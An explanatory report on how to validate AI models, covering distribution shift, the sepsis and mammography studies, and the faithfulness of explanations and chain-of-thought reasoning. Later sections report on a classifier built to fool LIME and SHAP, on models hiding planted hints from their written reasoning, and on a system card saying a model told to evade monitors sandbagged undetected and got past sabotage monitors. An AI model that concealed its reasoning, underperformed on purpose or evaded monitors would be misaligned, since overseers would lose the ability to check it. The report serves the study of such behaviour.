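The alarm separates ill patients from healthy ones as well as before, but there are now far more healthy patients for each ill one, so a larger share of its alarms are false. To get the share of correct alarms back to 47%, the hospital would have to cut false alarms from 10% of healthy patients to about 0.9%, and raising the alarm's threshold that far would make it miss many more ill patients.

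The AUC won't show this problem, because it doesn't depend on the share of patients who are ill. A buyer needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use, and its own base rate. Whether 7% is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm, and a nurse who can check one in a minute may find that rate acceptable.

The same arithmetic applies to software that marks military vehicles in drone images. If it has this sensitivity and specificity, and an army moves it from a front line where one vehicle in ten is military to a city where one in a thousand is, fewer than 1% of the vehicles it marks there will be military.

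### Networks that recognised the hospital

A network can also do worse because it learned the wrong thing. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but in only about 1% of the others. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave their beds, and the hospital's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had called only possible.

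One network, trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together, reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back X-rays from those two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai cases alone and 0.733 on the NIH cases alone. On the combined X-rays, a rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861.

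A network can apply that rule if it can tell where an X-ray came from. A second network trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of the image contained enough information to identify the hospital, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem.

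Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the clue was. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and changed only how those cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-back cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Only 39 of the Indiana patients had pneumonia, so the figures from there are imprecise, but the pattern across the three networks is clear. The more a network could gain by recognising the hospital, the better it did on the ordinary test and the worse it did elsewhere. A buyer choosing by the ordinary test would therefore have picked the network that did worst elsewhere.

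Researchers call this shortcut learning. It happened again with COVID-19, when many published networks seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their colleagues trained networks the same way, with all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). The networks learned to tell the collections apart, using clues such as text markers and the patient's position. Their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. DeGrave thought that clinical use of the published networks was rare or nonexistent, so they probably harmed few patients.

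Training a network only on the buyer's own patients doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network's score fell from 0.76 on its original test patients to 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

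An outside test can show that something has gone wrong, but often not why. Methods that try to show which parts of an image a network relied on can help find the shortcut. The next section discusses how far to trust them.

A network can pass a test at an outside hospital while relying on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, so a network meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the tube instead. This works on any hospital's archived cases but fails on a new patient who has no tube yet. Zech and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model on the cases doctors will use it for, which in an emergency department are untreated patients.

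### Equal scores, different networks

A network learns a shortcut when the wrong feature predicts the right answers in its training data. Sometimes two features predict those answers equally well, and which one the network uses is a matter of chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back cases but behave differently in use. They trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random starting point, and compared the results on harder tests. In one test, the networks graded eye photographs from a type of camera that was missing from their training data. Networks with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test had more varied scores on photographs from the new camera.

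Duede's objection to test scores rests on the same fact. The lender with ten equally good versions of its network couldn't tell from the held-back loans which ones relied on missed payments. But it can take last year's files, set every missed payment to zero as a payment holiday would, and run all ten versions on them. It can then reject the versions that forecast almost no defaults. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests. They take little time, but they cover only changes that someone has thought of.

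Underspecification also matters when a supplier updates its network. Retraining from new random numbers produces another model from the same set, which may match the old version on the supplier's test but perform differently on the hospital's scanners. Evidence about one version is therefore weak evidence about the next until someone has repeated at least the cheaper tests.

### An alarm for sepsis

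Distribution shift affects any model that learns from data, and the best-documented case in hospitals involves an ordinary statistical model rather than a neural network. In 2018 the US company Epic, which sells the patient-record software that many hospitals use, released an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that kills quickly unless doctors recognise it. Hundreds of hospitals installed the alarm. Its model was proprietary, so they couldn't see how it worked.

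Epic and University of Colorado Health had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for Epic's sepsis alarm. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan team tested the alarm on 38,455 stays in its own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The alarm went off for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The formula above gives the same 12%, using the alarm's sensitivity of 33%, its specificity of 83% and a base rate of 6.6%.

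The two sets of figures differ partly because they measured different things. Epic counted any case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team used a definition closer to the government's and dropped scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital. This is a good reason to check how a supplier defined a correct answer before reading its accuracy figures.

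COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, while alerts per day rose by 43%. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

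In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is built from many small decision trees and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold in each one so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

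| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score at which the alarm catches 60% | AUC | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time the AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the new version's performance varied from site to site. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a larger share of Oregon's alarms were true, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

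These results may overstate the alarm's performance. It was already in use, so an alert may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. At Michigan, the study also left out the 30% of sepsis cases that appeared in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score such patients reliably. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the old one.

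### Running the model in the shadows

A hospital can find most of these problems before anyone acts on the model if it starts with the least costly and risky tests. The first is local validation, which tests the model on the hospital's own past records. This shows how the model performs with the hospital's scanners, base rate and definitions, and lets the hospital choose its own threshold. A bank can do the same with its old loans, though missing outcomes limit the test.

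Old records are tidier than live ones, though, because staff fill in gaps and correct mistakes later. So the next step is a shadow run, in which the model works on live cases and nobody sees its output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The group trained Epic's new sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own visits from 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't change the outcomes that the researchers used to judge the model.

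The test covered 198,494 visits and did not interrupt any nurses. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Under the definition used to train the model, at the best-balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of cases but also flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about nine patients for each true case. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before the sepsis began.

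A shadow run can't show whether patients would be better off, because that depends on what staff do with the alarm. They might act sooner or learn to ignore it. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that an Epic sepsis alarm improved outcomes. In that before-and-after comparison, patients' odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the hospital switched the alarm on.

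Before-and-after comparisons of death rates are easy to misread. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 die. After the alarm arrives, staff look harder and also diagnose 50 mild cases they would previously have missed, and all of those patients recover. The death rate drops from 20% to 13%, even though the alarm has saved nobody.

A randomised trial avoids this. The hospital randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model, and records what happens to everyone in both groups. Trials are slow and expensive, so requiring one would be excessive for software that only sorts routine paperwork. For a model that changes who gets a diagnosis, a trial is the strongest evidence available.

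### The MASAI trial

The clearest example is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, either to that standard or to screening with a commercial neural network.

The network gave each mammogram in its group a score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also had the network's output to help them find cancers. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Counting them solves the problem of missing outcomes described in the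 previous section, because the count includes cancers that everyone overlooked at screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the main results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, gives the figures for workload and cancers found.

| | With the network | Two radiologists |
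|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | (standard) |

The sensitivity follows from the first two rows. With the network, screening detected 6.4 of the 7.95 total cancers found per 1,000 women, or 80.5%.

The trial's designers decided in advance that the new method would pass if the results ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the standard method's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, because the range includes no change. The difference was roughly 11 women, with 53,000 in each group. The trial did establish that one radiologist could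 read most of the scans without a large rise in missed cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening with the network found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Counting those as successes raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. However, there were fewer invasive interval cancers with the network (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), as one would expect if it was finding dangerous tumours earlier. The trial wasn't designed to test those differences.

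The trial counted the cancers that each method found and missed, so its results can be interpreted without knowing how the network scored a mammogram. London asks for this kind of evidence, which doesn't require settling the philosophical questions about opacity.

In MASAI, however, radiologists read every scan and made every decision, so its results don't show what would happen if a hospital used the network alone. Other studies have tested different combinations of radiologists and networks. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, according to the review, replacing one of two radiologists with a network found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did the network alone. In South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each scan, adding a network raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it, because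 the studies addressed different questions.

A hospital elsewhere must still check whether its own screening resembles Sweden's. A country that uses one radiologist per scan has no second reading to remove, so the 44% reduction does not apply there. Results also arrive late. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022 and the final analysis appeared in January 2026, by which time a supplier could have replaced the network with a new version. A local validation and a short shadow run can check whether the new version scores the hospital's mammograms much as the old one did, and they are far cheaper than another trial.

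### When sellers can choose which offers to accept

Unlike tumours, house sellers, fraudsters and enemy soldiers change their behaviour in response to the software used to make decisions about them. A good test result can therefore mislead, even if the test cases looked just like the later ones.

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to resell within months, using software to estimate each one's resale price. In November 2021 it announced it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, and the division lost about $880 million that year. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

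Part of the trouble was that the housing market changed. In the summer of 2021 US house prices were rising at nearly 20% a year, so a company that paid 4% too much could still break even by waiting a few months. When the rise slowed, the same mistake lost money. A record from a fast-rising market couldn't show how the business would do in a slower one.

Even with steady prices, Zillow would also have had a problem because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company uses software to set its offers on many houses, each worth $400,000. Half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero. Owners who know what their house is worth accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Zillow bought nearly 10,000 houses in the third quarter of 2021, and overpaying by $20,000 on each would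 come to about $200 million.

Real owners are less well informed than this, and some will take less for a quick sale, so the true effect would be smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that managers had raised offers above the software's figures to win more houses, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the model. But the example shows a limit of shadow running, because the software would have looked unbiased when tested against the sale prices of all houses. Only real offers could show which ones owners would accept, so such a buyer needs a small live trial with a limit on what it can lose.

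### Enemies who hide, and exercises that can't fully imitate them

Ordinary distribution shift also affects military systems. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental missile-recognition program that was trained on images from one angle and then given images from another. It reported about 90% confidence in its answers, but only about 25% were right. Early figures for Maven show a similar weakness. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven's models have changed since, so these figures don't measure its current accuracy, but a system trained for one theatre might still be less accurate in the next.

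More training pictures can fix errors caused by snow, but they help less against an opponent who is trying to defeat the software. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this makes it harder for image-recognition models to identify the aircraft. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers trained a detector for several days on marines walking around it. Eight marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box that a human sentry would have spotted, and one covered himself with branches from a fir tree. Testing the detector on held-back pictures of walking marines would not have revealed this weakness.

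Recent programmes test software that advises on plans as well as software for recognition. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which teams in a simulated operations centre chose responses to events with and without software that proposed courses of action. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software answered in about ten seconds and produced some 30 times as many options as the human teams. Robert Claude, a general involved, said that not all of them were viable. For the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's solutions were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of those that people produced unaided.

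Those results are striking, and comparing software with people on the same problems is the right method, but they measure speed, quantity and an assessment of whether a plan could work. Nobody carried out the plans against an opponent. In a simulation, the available forces are known and messages arrive on time, whereas in war the enemy jams radios and feeds false information to the software's sensors. A 97% score on the simulated problems therefore gives little idea of the score in a war, and the gap between the two probably grows as the enemy learns how the software works.

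An army can't randomise battles, but it can randomise exercises, giving some staffs the software and others their usual tools, then measuring how long each staff takes and how many wrong targets it chooses. It can also tell the opposing team how the software works, let them use any deception they like, and run the exercise again after they have had a month to practise. If the software's advantage disappears in the second round, the army learns before a battle that an enemy could adapt to the software.

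## Judging what an explanation of the model proves

Suppliers often explain their networks, sometimes to trace a fault found in testing and sometimes just to reassure a buyer. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a second method produces them after the network has given its output. Examples include a heat map laid over a chest X-ray and a list of the facts that raised a borrower's risk score. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, and interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the network.

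Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the network did. An explanation can sound sensible, and match what a doctor or loan officer already believes, without being faithful. People can test faithfulness by changing the cause that an explanation names and checking whether the output changes.

### Dividing a score among the facts behind it

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among the players of a game. Suppose a model gives a score of 0 with neither fact A nor fact B, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both. The amount each fact adds depends on which is added first, so Shapley's rule averages that amount over the possible orders.

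| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley share) | 20 | 30 |

For *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is a sum over every set S of the other facts:

share of *i* = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

v(S) is the score when the model is given only the facts in S, |S| is the number of facts in S, and the factorials count the orders in which *i* comes right after those facts. With 20 facts there are about a million sets to score, so programs usually score only a sample of them or use shortcuts that suit the type of model.

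The shares don't show the interaction between A and B, though they look like a complete account because they always add up to the whole score (here 20 + 30 = 50). Together, A and B add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the rule gives half of that bonus to each. A model with no interaction can have the same shares.

| | Model with an interaction | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
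| Score with A alone | 10 | 20 |
| Score with B alone | 20 | 30 |
| Score with both | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley shares of A and B | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |
| Fall in the score if A is missing | 30 | 20 |

An applicant who learns that A counts for 20 points will probably expect the score to fall by 20 without it. That is true of only one of the two models, and the shares don't show which one the bank has.

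### Which borrower to compare with

The lender's seven-number network can't run with the debts left blank. SHAP fills in the gap with values from reference borrowers, and the choice of those borrowers changes the explanation.

An attribution is hard to interpret unless the supplier states the reference, the borrower with whom the applicant is compared. The network gives a 50% chance of default to the applicant with debts of one and a half times income and one missed payment. It gives 32% to a fairly typical borrower, with debts at 40% of income and no missed payments. If that borrower is the reference, the debts account for 13 of the 18 points of difference and the missed payment for 5. If the reference is a borrower with the same heavy debts as the applicant but no missed payments, the difference is 7 points and the missed payment accounts for all of it. Both calculations are correct, but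 they compare the applicant with different borrowers.

If SHAP had compared this applicant with the typical borrower, it would have cast doubt on the letter that blamed the refusal on the missed payment. Running the network again without the missed payment is a simpler and more direct test.

### Evidence against attributions

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested heat maps that colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, until it could no longer recognise anything. A faithful map should have changed along with the network. Some did, including those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the higher layers became random.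 They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained network. A radiologist could easily find such a map convincing because it neatly outlines the lung.

Passing this check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the map is right about which parts of the image mattered.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their own work, and they had no agreed way to settle it. Two methods may be answering different questions, as with the two reference borrowers, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But a bank with six methods to choose from can pick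 the explanation that looks best.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether raising an input slightly would raise the output.

Two models can have the same SHAP attribution even though the same change to an input would lower one forecast and raise the other. Suppose a model forecasts a person's risk of default from their debts alone, its average forecast is 20%, and it gives an applicant 30%. SHAP attributes all 10 points of the difference to the debts, however the model uses them. If the forecast rises steadily with debt, paying some off would lower the applicant's forecast. But a model might treat people with few debts as risky because they have little credit history, and its forecast might fall as debt rises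 around the applicant's level. Paying some off would then raise the forecast.

The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real models. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For an applicant who asks what would have changed the decision, this is more useful than a list of each input's share in it.

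### Newer tests of explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses each fact, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this on 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model. They turned each explanation into one curve per fact, added up the curves, and compared the totals with the model's predictions on new cases. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if the match is perfect and 0 if the rebuilt version does no better than always giving the average prediction.

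SHAP scored 0.80. Two methods that plot the model's average response to each fact scored 0.71 and 0.70. LIME, which fits a simple model to small variations on a single case, scored 0.54, partly because it understates the size of each effect. When the researchers shuffled the values on SHAP's curves, its score fell to −0.42, so scores depend on what an explanation contains.

SHAP's score of 0.80 is respectable for a summary, but the totals miss about a fifth of the variation in the model's predictions. Most of that is probably due to interactions between inputs, which separate curves can't show. The score describes SHAP's average over many cases, but for any single applicant the shares always add up exactly to the forecast, whether or not they help anyone understand it.

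For the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt versions with what actually happened. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, the version rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895, and a simple model that adds up one curve per fact, fitted directly to the data, had 0.900. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, at least for data in tables. A bank that is content with a one-curve-per-fact account of its network could use such a model instead of the network and have an exact account.

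The same study shows that quality scores for explanations can be misleading. When the researchers deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on two common measures, complexity and sparseness. Both measures reward explanations that concentrate on a few facts, even if those facts are the wrong ones.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that different explanation methods should agree in comparable situations and that each method should be consistent across related cases. They treat self-consistency as a precondition, because methods can all agree and still be wrong. A lender could test for both by running SHAP and LIME on the same refusal, then running each again on an applicant whose debts are £50 higher.

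Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods run the model on artificial variations of real records. The researchers built a classifier that decided by race when it received a real record, and by a harmless fact when the record looked artificial. LIME's explanations mostly named the harmless fact, and SHAP's often did. Agreement between methods is therefore good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A supplier could exploit this to hide something, and a bank can guard against it by altering real files slightly and checking the model's output directly.

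### Planting a hint in the question

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so they need no second method to produce an explanation. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers must know what influenced the answer, so they introduce an influence themselves.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

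It did in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The kind of hint mattered a great deal. (Young left the sixth hint, a reordering of the options, out of this comparison because it added no text to look for.)

| The hint | Reasoning that admitted using it |
|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
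| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission gives this answer | 79.4% |

The hints with the lowest rates are the ones most like the information people see in everyday work. A loan file often includes an earlier decision, and a patient's notes often include a senior doctor's opinion.

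Young followed the design of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. His hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient and the model may have changed, so the difference isn't evidence that models have improved. Comparisons within his own test are safer. DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, against 56.3% for an earlier model from the same family. Larger models did not reliably do better.

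Even these rates are uncertain, because they depend on the method of judging. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent only doubtful cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B it gave 98.9%, compared with 68.3% under the first method.

A bigger problem is that most users don't read the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that the models answered briefly because the instructions asked for exactly one answer. Either way, an officer who saw only the final answer would seldom learn of the hint's influence.

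Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user may therefore get a good answer with a false account of how the model reached it.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so the rates above may not hold for ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard tests without adding anything to the questions. Models trained to reason at length reasoned faithfully more often than others, but not always. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model answers yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gives a plausible argument each time.

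*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes another problem, in which the reasoning contains nothing false but leaves out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. For someone judging a loan recommendation, such an omission is nearly as bad as a false reason.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that such reasoning tends to be faithful. It also cites work showing that a model may settle on an answer long before it stops writing, so that the rest of the text plays no real part in reaching it. If a model has to work out the total interest on a loan whose rate changes three times, it probably does the calculation in the written steps, and a clerk can check them. If a model is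 asked whether a business plan sounds sensible, it may reach a judgement before it writes any reasons.

An institution can run the hint test on its own work. Suppose a bank adds a note to each of 200 past applications saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model's recommendation changes in 30 files and its written reasons mention the note in 12 of them, the reasons left out a known influence in the other 18. A military staff could add a line saying that the commander prefers the northern route. The test also measures how easily a stray remark changes the advice, which is more important than the reasons. It covers only the influences that somebody thought to add.

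### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Reading a model's reasoning can be useful even if the reasoning isn't fully faithful, as long as signs of trouble tend to appear in it, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them in sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial".

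These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which a bank's staff would have no reason to do. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall, and it saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The results therefore don't show that Astra's reasoning misleads ordinary users. But a newer and better-behaved model can, as these tests show, be harder to check by reading its reasoning, so an institution that relies on that check should repeat its hint test with every new version.

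The trend may continue. Astra uses a looped design, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more calculation before it writes anything down. Outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until no one could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

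### Changing a number inside the network

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal numbers as well as what it writes. Their basic experiment is to change one of those numbers and see how the output changes. An analyst can do the same with the lender's network. For the borrower with debts at 40% of income and one missed payment, B is about 0.47 and the forecast is 35%. If the analyst sets B to zero and changes nothing else, the forecast rises to 39%, so B lowers this borrower's forecast by about four points. She can measure this effect without having a name for B.

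In a large network, the researchers first have to find a quantity worth changing. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept, such as "this X-ray came from Mount Sinai", from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

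Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds for each word in the model's vocabulary an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. The lens calculates how a small change in *h* at one layer would change the list at the final layer, and averages the result over many positions in a thousand passages:

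J = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(layer)

Multiplying *h* by J, then applying the model's usual step for turning its final list into words, gives a ranking of words. The averaging shows what a pattern generally makes the model likely to write, rather than its effect in any one sentence.

The researchers then gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completed it with 8. The word "spider" appeared nowhere in the question or the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the layers. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the spider pattern for the ant pattern:

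new h = h + V × (swapped c − c)

V holds the two patterns, and *c* holds two numbers that measure how strongly *h* contains each. If the strengths were 5 for spider and 1 for ant, they become 1 for spider and 5 for ant, and the rest of *h* stays the same. The model then output 6.

One example could be luck, so the researchers tried 50 questions of this kind with randomly chosen replacements. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also considered whether the pattern for "ant" might already contain some of the pattern for "6", the number of legs an ant has. Swapping the answers took effect in later layers than swapping the animals, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first and then the number of legs.

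Another experiment showed that a model can represent a concept without relying on it for the task at hand. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, but the model relied on that pattern only to name the author.

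### How much of a model's behaviour these accounts cover

The patterns that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The 70% success rate applies to short factual questions that the researchers chose because they need an intermediate step. Neither figure measures the share of the model's behaviour that the lens explains.

Removing the patterns the lens finds gives a better idea of how much the model depends on them. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model without them still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing, and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model. Banks commonly use language models to sort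 customer messages and extract facts from documents, and for those jobs the lens could miss most of what determines the answer.

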